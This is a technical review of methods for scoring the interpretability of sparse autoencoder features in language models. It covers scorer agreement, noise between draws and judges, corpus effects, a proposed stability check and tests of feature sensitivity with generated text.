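| SAE design | Mean with GPT-5-mini | Mean with GPT-5 | Correlation |
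|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

The designs rank in the same order with both scorers, and no mean moved by more than 0.009. This is good evidence that one scorer can replace the other for computing averages, at least for two models from the same developer. The evidence is weaker for single features, because a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance unshared.

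The two scorers' agreement on the order also doesn't establish that C²R makes features easier to describe, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that it does. C²R's lead over BatchTopK was 0.003 with GPT-5-mini, and it disappeared when they retrained SAEs of both designs with five random seeds. The means were then 0.9309 for C²R and 0.9311 for BatchTopK, with margins of about 0.005 and 0.010.

### The scorer's instructions

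Published scoring prompts differ in ways that could plausibly affect the score. The prompt that Jin and colleagues print tells the scorer not to be "overly specific" in interpreting the description, which encourages it to accept borderline passages. The purity prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print encourages the scorer to reject such passages, because it asks for conservative ratings and for the lower rating when in doubt.

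In the earlier example, the watermelon feature had a SAEBench score of 12/14 and an AUC of 0.825. If a more lenient instruction led the scorer to accept both the window about pickled melon rind and a second silent window, the SAEBench score would stay at 12/14 but the AUC would rise to 0.90. The same rewording could therefore look harmless in a paper that reports the SAEBench score and like an improvement in one that reports the AUC.

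Worked examples also set a standard for how strictly to apply a description. The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues reuses the tight end description from their fuzzing prompt, and its sample answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. This example could reasonably lead a scorer to interpret other descriptions loosely too, or leave it unclear how loosely to interpret them.

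The same prompt includes an instruction to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection passages have no labelled tokens. The phrase appears to be left over from fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues use the same instruction, and the prompts they print for detection and fuzzing contain no worked examples that might clear up the confusion. This confusion may have lowered their scores, but nobody has tested it. A fairly simple test would be to vary the scorer's instructions while keeping the descriptions and passages the same.

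### Scoring features without descriptions

Paulo and Belrose don't use an explainer. They count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some examples can tell which other passages activate it, even if no one can put the pattern into words. Their main test is intruder detection, which they tried on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model.

The program picks one tenth (a decile) of the feature's range of activation strengths and takes four activating passages from it. It adds an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one. Each passage has 32 tokens. The program marks the active tokens in the four activating passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The scorer receives some worked examples, then the five passages as a numbered list, and picks the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles,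 and guessing would give 20%. For the watermelon feature, the scorer might receive four passages with "watermelon" marked and one about a court case with "the" marked.

This removes the description, the explainer and the explainer's prompt. The scorer still has instructions and worked examples, and someone still has to choose the number of passages, their length and how to mark tokens. Some of these choices clearly affect the result. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile than on the weakest. The source of the intruder also matters. When Paulo and Belrose used an intruder that activated the same feature at a different strength, Llama 3.1 70B never did better than 51%.

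The score also depends on which model does the scoring. Across 56 features, the scores from Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91. Llama 3.1 8B correlated with them at only 0.58 to 0.65, and its accuracy of 27% was not far above guessing.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a method with no instructions at all, example embedding scoring. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. The program then takes a new activating passage $q^+$ and compares it with $N$ activating passages $e_i^+$ and $N$ silent ones $e_i^-$:

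$$\Delta_+=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q^+,e_i^+)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q^+,e_i^-)\right)$$

A positive value means the new passage is closer to the activating group. The program does the reverse for a new silent passage, and combines many such comparisons into an AUC. The method is fast and needs no prompt, but its scores match human judgments much less closely than those from intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model doesn't correctly interpret the markers around active tokens, and so compares whole passages when the feature may depend on a single word.

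## Noise from the examples drawn and from the judge itself

Two audits from 2026 tested how much scores change when an evaluation is repeated. Chanin ran SAEBench's autointerp test five times on the same dictionary and got nearly the same score every time. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each feature on five draws of example passages and found that its score on one draw hardly predicted its score on the next. These results can both be right because Chanin averaged over 1,000 features, while van der Ben and colleagues looked at features one by one. This explanation fits detection well, but not simulation and purity, whose averages also changed.

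### What the two audits measured

Chanin evaluated each of four public dictionaries with five random seeds, in two ways. The standard version drew a new random sample of 1,000 features for each run, while the other used the same 1,000 features for all five runs.

| Dictionary | New features each run: mean | Standard deviation | Same features each run: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
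| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 features | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.858 | 0.003 |

On the largest dictionary, the standard deviation with new features is 0.5% of the mean, and the minimum reliable difference is 0.016.

For each feature, van der Ben and colleagues took the 100 passages with the highest activations and drew ten of them at random, five times. The explainer wrote a new description for each draw, and the scorer graded it. They did this for 239 features on Pythia-160M and 159 on Apertus-8B.

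| Score | Model | ICC across draws | Top-ten overlap (1 = chance) | Lowest and highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.8 | −0.12, 0.52 |
| Simulation | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 1.0 | −0.13, 0.46 |
| Detection | Pythia-160M | 0.18 | 2.1 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| Detection | Apertus-8B | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia-160M | 0.35 | 6.2 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 4.5 | 0.52, 0.53 |
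| Purity | Pythia-160M | −0.01 | 1.7 | 0.30, 0.62 |
| Purity | Apertus-8B | −0.08 | 2.2 | 0.28, 0.61 |

All the ICCs are poor by the usual guideline. The overlap figures are lifts over a very low chance level, since two random lists of ten from 239 features share 0.4 features on average. The top-ten lists from two draws shared two or three features for fuzzing and about one or none for the other scores.

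### Why a steady average can have unsteady parts

SAEBench's autointerp score is a form of detection, so the detection rows are the ones to set against Chanin's results. Write the score of feature $i$ in run $r$ as an overall mean, a stable part that belongs to the feature, and an error that changes with every run:

$$s_{ir}=\mu+f_i+e_{ir}$$

Let the stable parts have variance $\sigma_f^2$ and the errors $\sigma_e^2$. If each run samples $N$ new features and all the errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is

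$$\text{SE}(\bar{s})=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2}{N}}$$

The standard error of the mean over $N$ features shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, whereas the ICC doesn't depend on $N$. With invented variances of 0.002 between features and 0.020 within them, the ICC is $0.002/0.022\approx0.09$, which is about what van der Ben and colleagues found for detection. A single feature's score has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from run to run, while the features' average scores over many runs have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The mean over 1,000 features has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.022/1000}\approx0.005$, close to Chanin's 0.004.

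The mean detection scores in the draw experiment fit this account reasonably well. Given the noise in single features, the means of the five draws should have a standard deviation of about 0.003 on Pythia-160M and 0.004 on Apertus-8B. The observed values are 0.007 and 0.002.

Chanin also evaluated the 16,000-feature dictionary with samples of 200 features instead of 1,000, which should multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}\approx2.2$, from 0.003 to about 0.007. The measured value was 0.010, which is close enough for an estimate from three runs. But the mean also fell from 0.820 to 0.790, and a smaller random sample shouldn't lower it that much. Chanin attributes the differences in absolute scores to the reduced configuration, but the only change listed for autointerp is the number of features. Something else presumably differed between the two sets of runs and moved the score by more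 than the minimum reliable difference.

### When all the features move together

The square-root rule depends on the errors being independent. If a run also shifts every feature's score by the same amount, and this shift has variance $\sigma_c^2$, the variance of the mean becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2}{N}+\sigma_c^2$$

and no number of features will reduce the last term.

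Mean detection and fuzzing scores are stable across most conditions, as Van der Ben and colleagues report, but mean simulation scores vary widely between draws. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Their standard deviation is 0.24, whereas independent errors would give about 0.02. The draws have the same order by mean simulation score on Apertus-8B. The order for purity is different, but it is also the same on both models. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, so each draw probably had some property that affected all the features at once.

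The cause isn't obvious. Simulation and purity both depend on how strongly a feature is active on each passage, whereas detection and fuzzing depend only on which answers are right. If the program used the same five seeds for every feature, a draw may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages, and some sets of ranks may produce higher scores than others. This is a guess, but repeating the experiment with a separate seed for each feature would test it.

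The shared shift also lowers the one-way ICCs in the table. A rough recalculation from van der Ben and colleagues' published means and standard deviations, ignoring the shift, gives ICCs of about 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia-160M, and about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity on Apertus-8B. Single-feature scores are therefore still very unreliable, and the averages are also unreliable.

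The explainer described their most striking example, feature 2208 on Pythia-160M, in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. After subtracting each draw's mean, four of the five simulation scores are within 0.09 of zero, and the second is 0.46. Most of this feature's apparent instability comes from the whole set's scores shifting between draws.

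Van der Ben and colleagues also use the example to make a point that still holds, which is that comparing descriptions takes little compute but would not have revealed this instability. They turned the descriptions into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. On Pythia-160M, it averaged 0.89 between descriptions from different draws and 0.85 between descriptions from different explainers. But simulation scores agreed far less across draws than across explainers. Similar descriptions can therefore get different scores, and the team suspects that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring.

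The draw experiment is also harsher than a typical rerun. In their other experiments, van der Ben and colleagues always used a feature's ten strongest passages, which stay the same when someone repeats the evaluation on the same text. With those passages, mean simulation scores for Pythia-160M on the Pile were about 0.7, compared with an average of 0.19 across the draws. Always using the ten strongest passages would remove this source of noise, but it would test descriptions only where the feature is most active.

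### Which uses survive

Chanin's results support comparing dictionaries by their mean autointerp scores if the gap is large enough. A lead of 0.03 over 1,000 features is well beyond the noise of repeated evaluation. The 0.003 lead that Jin and colleagues first found for C²R over BatchTopK, using 128 features, would not be well beyond that noise even with 1,000.

Chanin considers autointerp reliable in a single run for almost any plausible comparison, but the same audit found that scores also vary with the training seed and checkpoint. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each one repeatedly during training. The spread between the four was only 1.8 times the jitter from one checkpoint to the next, and Chanin compares picking a winner from one checkpoint at that ratio to a coin flip. A second set had four variants of one design, each trained from three random seeds. The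 choice of variant accounted for 16% of the variance in autointerp scores, the training seed for 11%, and movement between checkpoints for 72%. The highest-scoring variant was not the same for all three seeds. Because of this variation, a gap can exceed 0.016 without reflecting a difference in design.

The draw results undermine any use that depends on particular features, such as steering with the ten best or keeping only features that score at least 0.9. A researcher can repair this by averaging several draws for each feature. The reliability of an average of $R$ draws is

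$$\text{ICC}_R=\frac{R\cdot\text{ICC}}{1+(R-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Detection would need 14 draws per feature on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75. Simulation and purity would need the same draws for all the features being compared, because otherwise the shared shift would favour some features over others.

These figures may be too pessimistic for SAEBench, which always gives the explainer the ten strongest windows. Chanin's two kinds of run allow a crude estimate of the ICC for SAEBench. The variance of the mean is $(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2)/N$ when every run uses new features and $\sigma_e^2/N$ when the features stay the same. Averaged over the four dictionaries, the second variance is about half the first, which implies an ICC of about 0.5. Because there are only five runs of each kind and the standard deviations are rounded to a single digit, any ICC from 0 to about 0.8 would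 fit the data.

### How much noise comes from the judge

Chanin ran the test on a fixed set of features to separate the judge's own randomness from the variation caused by sampling different features. Fixing the features halved the standard deviation on the larger Gemma Scope dictionary, from 0.004 to 0.002, but made no difference on the smaller one. Five runs are too few for either result to be strong evidence.

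The remaining noise probably isn't all due to the judge. Each run used a new seed and recomputed the activations, so it may have used different text windows, and the explainer wrote new descriptions. The fixed-feature runs are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the judge's contribution. A standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 for the mean of 1,000 features corresponds to 0.06 to 0.09 for a single feature, or about one verdict in fourteen.

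Using the same features in every run makes a score more repeatable but doesn't make the sample more representative. On the two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the fixed sample scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher than the average of the random samples. Rerunning the fixed sample would not reveal an offset like this. Each dictionary has its own features, so researchers also can't cancel the offset by using the same features for another dictionary.

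Language-model judges in other fields contradict themselves on identical input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, a yes-or-no question much like detection. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When the judges picked the better of two conversations or declared a tie, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

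Llama 3.1 70B is also the scorer Paulo and colleagues used for detection and fuzzing. Its poor result on summaries doesn't directly apply to those tasks, since deciding whether a passage mentions watermelons is easier than checking a summary for factual errors.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (SAEBench's judge) and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of these reversals may come from a preference for whichever answer appears first. The models received identical input each time only when they rated single answers from 1 to 10. The ICC across 50 repeats was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, which averaged more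 than 9 out of 10, so the narrow range of scores probably lowered both figures.

The contradictions were concentrated in certain questions. About half of the 29 pairs had reversal rates below 10%, averaging 2.9%, and the others averaged 23.6%. If detection behaves similarly, most of the judge's noise would come from borderline windows, such as the one about pickled melon rind, and features with vague descriptions would have the noisiest scores. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies tested a scorer of feature descriptions.

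Setting the temperature to zero removes some of this noise, because the model then picks its most probable next token instead of sampling. Yagubyan found that this cut reversals from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It may also reduce accuracy somewhat. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that each judge agreed with people slightly less often without sampling than in an average sampled run. Taking the majority of three sampled runs worked best, with a gain of 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run.

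Averages over many items are steadier here too. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

### Changing the corpus

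Van der Ben and colleagues also described and scored the same features on four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code from GitHub. Detection had an ICC of 0.15 on Pythia-160M and 0.41 on Apertus-8B. The other three scores had ICCs between 0.02 and 0.16. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on code, while the mean detection score was slightly higher on code than on the other corpora.

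Specialised features could account for some of this disagreement. For example, the explainer described one Pythia-160M feature as specific bacterial species on the Pile and as computer viruses on GitHub. Both descriptions scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79), so the feature may well represent infection in general, and each corpus may show a different part of it.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation isn't the whole explanation. As evidence, they report that the top-ten overlap between the Pile and C4 on simulation is 0.68 times chance on both Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. But their average over all pairs of corpora is also 0.68 on Pythia-160M, and it is 0.97 on Apertus-8B, so the figure may not be specific to the Pile and C4.

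Any disagreement between the two corpora may arise partly because changing the corpus also changes the passages. Showing that the corpus itself matters would require lower agreement between corpora than between two samples from the same corpus. The published figures don't show this, since agreement for detection on Apertus-8B was much higher across corpora (0.41) than across draws from the Pile (0.07). These figures aren't fairly comparable, though, because the two experiments chose their passages differently and the features' scores were more spread out in the corpus experiment. Scoring every feature on two separate samples from each corpus would settle the question.

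The corpus also determines which features get a score. In the experiment, 258 Pythia-160M features were active on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 were active on at least one from Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages cut the number of Apertus-8B features from 264 to 130. Two papers that use different corpora may therefore report averages over different kinds of features, even when they start from the same random sample.

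### Pipeline choices against SAE designs

The main claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that choices in the evaluation pipeline account for more of the variance in scores than the design of the SAE does. They compared three designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and the standard ReLU SAE) and estimated each factor's share of the variance, in percent:

| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
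|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia-160M | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus-8B | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia-160M | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus-8B | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia-160M | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus-8B | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia-160M | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus-8B | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

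These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in the first row, but both lead to the same conclusion.

The variance shares exaggerate the contrast, because they don't seem to measure the same thing for every factor. On Pythia-160M, mean simulation scores varied more between the three designs (a standard deviation of 0.077) than between the four corpora (0.060), yet the decomposition attributes 38% of the variance to the corpus and 2% to the design. Most of the corpus share must therefore come from changes in the scores of individual features, which largely cancel out in the mean. The design's share can't include such changes, because the features of one SAE have no counterparts in another.

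The shares also matter less for comparisons within one paper. If a researcher scores two SAEs on the same corpus with the same explainer, a corpus that lowers both mean scores equally doesn't distort the comparison. It does so only if it lowers one mean more than the other, or if the two scores come from different papers.

There is simpler evidence for the paper's warning about such comparisons. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE had a mean detection score of 0.700, against 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two designs. The gap is more than half a standard deviation, although van der Ben and colleagues describe all the effects on this model as small. But the same SAE averaged only 0.617 in the explainer experiment. If that score had appeared in one paper and the other designs' scores in another, a reader comparing them would conclude that the three designs were equally good.

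### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for researchers to run before they treat a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The researcher picks one factor, by default the draw, and repeats the evaluation several times while changing only that. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap of the top features is at least twice chance. The authors also ask every paper to report five things:

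- the corpus, with its size and domain
- how many activating examples it used and how it selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer and its prompt, although earlier studies had found that weaker scorers give lower scores. It also leaves out the number of features, which is needed to calculate the standard error of a mean.

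The check is sensible for selecting features but poorly suited to comparing SAE designs. The invented example above would fail it with an ICC of 0.09, even though its mean over 1,000 features is accurate to about 0.005. The relevant figure for comparing means is the standard deviation of the mean across repeated runs, as in Chanin's audit. It would also show a shift shared by all the features, which the overlap of top features can't detect.

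None of the four scores passes the whole check on the paper's own draws. Fuzzing comes closest, since it passes on overlap for both models and has the highest ICCs, but it was the least stable of the four when the researchers changed the wording. Passing the check on draws therefore doesn't show that a score would pass when the wording or corpus varies.

Van der Ben and colleagues call passing a minimum condition but not a guarantee of validity. For example, the explainer described one of their Apertus-8B features as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. The four simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A researcher who looked only at the scores would call this feature stable and fairly well understood, but the four descriptions have almost nothing in common.

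A judge can also make the same mistake every time. If a scorer always accepts passages about summer fruit as evidence of watermelons, its verdicts will be perfectly repeatable, and more draws or seeds will make the score more precise without correcting it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore separately measures how often small open-weight models repeat their own scores when grading written answers and how well those scores match people's.

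## Feature sensitivity measured with generated text

Autointerp scores hardly reflect cases where a feature should have been active but wasn't, and making the scores more repeatable wouldn't fix this. SAEBench's test randomly picks the windows of text where the feature is inactive, so for a watermelon feature, almost none of them mention watermelons. If one did, the scorer would probably list it as active, and the error would count against the description. But such windows are so rare that a watermelon feature that was inactive on half of all sentences about watermelons could still score close to 1.

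Let $C$ mean that a text contains the concept and $A$ that the feature is active on it. Then

$$\text{specificity}=P(C\mid A),\qquad \text{sensitivity}=P(A\mid C)$$

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about watermelons, and a feature is active on 100 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.1. A researcher who reads only the 100 activating passages will find watermelons in every one but learn nothing about the other 900. Tian and colleagues explain why this matters using a feature for harmful requests. If the feature is active on all such requests, researchers can study its role to learn how the model handles harmful requests in general. If it is active on only some, they learn only about those and could easily mistake the result for a general one.

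One known cause of misses is feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (2024). Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. When one concept contains another, the SAE can use fewer features by leaving the general one off wherever the specific one is on. A mathematics feature may then fail to activate on algebra text because a separate algebra feature is active there.

### Tests that start from a description

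To measure a feature's sensitivity, a researcher needs text that contains the feature's concept and was chosen without looking at the feature's activations. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, searched for such text in a large dataset. They took four concepts from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reissued in 2026), a report on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets, each 128 tokens long, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 activated the corresponding feature on at least one token.

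The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely for its feature to be tested. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The tourist attractions feature, for example, was inactive on a passage about Angkor Wat that Claude had rated 9. A different feature, for the history of tourist attractions, was active on every snippet rated 9 or 10.

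With dataset filtering, Claude only has to recognise a concept, not think of every way it might come up. But the method needs a very large number of ratings per concept, and the results depend on the label. For example, "Monuments and popular tourist destinations" may be too broad a label for what the feature represents. Turner and colleagues concluded that their loose labels didn't describe the features perfectly, and that several features may together represent a broad topic.

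Having a language model write test sentences from the description is quicker, and EleutherAI did this for SAE features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested descriptions of 300 neurons with generated sentences. For neurons, a failure is fairly clear evidence against the description, because the neuron is part of the model. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation, so a failure may mean the description is wrong or the feature is poor. Tian and colleagues designed their test to remove this ambiguity.

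*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high interpretability score, but the feature would be inactive on most new sentences written from that description. The feature would look insensitive because its description is too broad. The paper replaces English descriptions with short token patterns containing wildcards, which are more exact but can't capture much meaning.

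Two later studies indicate how much the description matters. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured how often text written from a description activates the feature. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 21% with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 39% with GPT-5's, 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 46% with those from an explainer they trained themselves. Their explainer had an advantage on this test because they had used the activations of generated text as its training reward. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 revise its descriptions after testing them on the feature. On layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, this raised the rate from 30% to 80%. They tested only ten features per layer, but the increase is large given that only the descriptions changed.

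### Generating text from the examples

Tian and colleagues leave out the description and ask a language model to imitate the examples. They run the model under study and its SAE over 2 million tokens of text, in 128-token sequences. For each feature, they collect fifteen 21-token snippets, with the same mix of top-activating and weighted windows that SAEBench gives its explainer.

GPT-4.1-mini receives the snippets with the active tokens marked, and writes ten new texts in a single query. The instructions tell it to keep whatever the examples share, to vary only what they vary, and to mark the tokens that should activate the feature. For the watermelon feature, the new texts include a list of sorbet ingredients and a birthday eating contest. Tian and colleagues then run the ten texts through the model and the SAE. If $A_i(t)$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active on text $t$ and 0 otherwise, the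 estimated sensitivity is

$$\hat{S}_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}A_i(t_j)$$

No language model grades anything, since the activations alone decide the score. The language model's influence is all in the choice of test texts. (The prompt in the paper's appendix asks for eleven texts, not ten, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

This sensitivity is narrower than the kind Turner and colleagues measured. Tian and colleagues describe it as the sensitivity one would measure with a perfect description, precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples and no broader. If a feature is active on watermelons only in recipes, all fifteen snippets and the new texts will be recipes. The feature could then score 1 while missing every watermelon in a farming report. The high scores of most of Tian and colleagues' features are therefore consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that the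 features they tested were mostly inactive.

### Results for single features and for dictionaries

To study individual features, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 from a Gemma Scope dictionary of one million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 2,061 passed their filters. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature is active (−0.06) or with how closely its direction matches that of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary (0.06). The correlation between sensitivity and SAEBench's autointerp score was 0.24.

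Of the 1,347 features with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, although it is only 6%. It is still a problem for anyone who selects features by autointerp score, because the score does not show which features these are. In a blinded check, people judged that most of the texts that failed to activate a feature resembled its examples.

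There were also features with high sensitivity and low autointerp scores. Tian and colleagues inspected some of them, found that they looked interpretable, and mainly blamed noise in the autointerp test. Such noise also weakens the correlation of 0.24. If the two measures have reliabilities $R_a$ and $R_s$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_s}$$

Nobody has measured the reliability of sensitivity, but suppose it is 0.8, which is a guess. If the reliability of autointerp scores is 0.5, the crude estimate from Chanin's audit, the true correlation between the two measures would be about 0.38. If it is 0.18, the figure van der Ben and colleagues found for detection on Pythia-160M, the true correlation would be about 0.63. The two measures may therefore have much more in common than the published correlation suggests. High-scoring features that fail on nearly every new text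 are better evidence than that correlation that the measures differ.

Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 at one million. Tian and colleagues also tested 112 SAEs from SAEBench, which covered seven designs and had 4,000 to 65,000 features each. Sensitivity fell with width for every design they compared, including Matryoshka, which was meant to avoid the usual problems of larger dictionaries.

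At a fixed width, SAEs that use more features per token had higher sensitivity. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a feature that activates more readily will miss fewer cases, and a sensitivity score doesn't penalise false alarms. *A is for Absorption* tested how well single features identify a word's first letter. In SAEs with few active features per token, these features were usually right when active but missed many cases, while in SAEs with many, they missed fewer cases but were wrong more often when active.

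### The error from ten texts

Each feature's score comes from only ten texts. If the feature has probability $p$ of being active on each text, and the texts are independent, each result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The sum of ten results has ten times that variance, and dividing the sum by ten divides the variance by 100. The standard error of the score is therefore

$$\text{SE}(\hat{S})=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10}}$$

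| True sensitivity | Standard error | Chance of a score of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 62% |

If all 1,347 features with high autointerp scores had a true sensitivity of 0.86, roughly the average for dictionaries of this size, about ten of them would score 0.5 or less by chance, and almost certainly none would score 0.2 or less. So chance can't account for most of the 82. But 82 is probably somewhat too high, because most features have high sensitivity and chance will therefore move more of them from above 0.5 to below it than the reverse. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.26 would score zero in about 5% of runs, so a score of zero doesn't show that a feature's true sensitivity is zero.

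These figures assume independent texts, but GPT-4.1-mini writes all ten in one query, from the same fifteen snippets, and sees the earlier ones as it writes the next. If it misreads the pattern, it may repeat the mistake in every text. With an average correlation of $\rho$ between the results for any two texts, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat{S})=\frac{p(1-p)}{10}\,(1+9\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error at $p=0.5$ from 0.16 to 0.26. A single query could also reduce the noise, because a model that can see its earlier texts can avoid repeating them. Tian and colleagues chose one query because it gave more varied texts than several separate ones. They report no repeat of the test on the same features, so it is unknown whether the net effect is more or less noise than the formula for independent texts gives. Repeating the test with new snippets and a new query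 would settle this, and would also measure the reliability assumed in the correction above.

They did check for copying, which would make the test too easy. For each pair of texts, they measured the longest run of shared tokens that ended at an activating token:

| Pair of texts for the same feature | Two or more shared tokens | Five or more shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
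| One real example and one generated text | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini seldom copied long phrases from the examples. The texts it generated resemble one another more than real examples do, which is consistent with the concern that they may not be independent. However, shared phrases only roughly indicate whether a feature will respond to the texts in the same way.

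The averages for whole dictionaries are more reliable. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$, however strongly the ten texts depend on one another. With about 485 features per SAE at a width of one million and 1,144 at a width of 65,000, the standard errors of the two averages are at most 0.016 and 0.008. The gap between the averages is about 0.07, four times its largest possible standard error. But this calculation doesn't account for bias in the generator. Wide dictionaries tend to have more specific features, and GPT-4.1-mini may be worse at imitating these, which would lower their scores even if the features were reliable.

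### How the generated texts can fail

In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the generator's prompt alongside the examples. The generated texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Tian and colleagues give no figures for this, but it agrees with the large effects of description quality in *SAEExplainer* and *SAGE*. Adding seemingly helpful information to the prompt can therefore lower a feature's sensitivity score even when the feature hasn't changed.

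Another problem is that the target word often comes earlier in generated texts than in real snippets. A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the words after "watermelon" can't help activate the feature there. Real snippets usually have ten tokens before the target, but about 30% of the generated texts have five or fewer, and 1.5% start with the target.

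Most of these texts still activate the feature, but they fail more often than texts with longer openings. Tian and colleagues call this a slight limitation of the test, but it matters more for the most extreme results. Eight features had autointerp scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues think three of these may have scored zero because the generated passages begin immediately with the target text. A simple remedy would be to require at least ten tokens before the target, or to report scores separately for texts with long and short openings.

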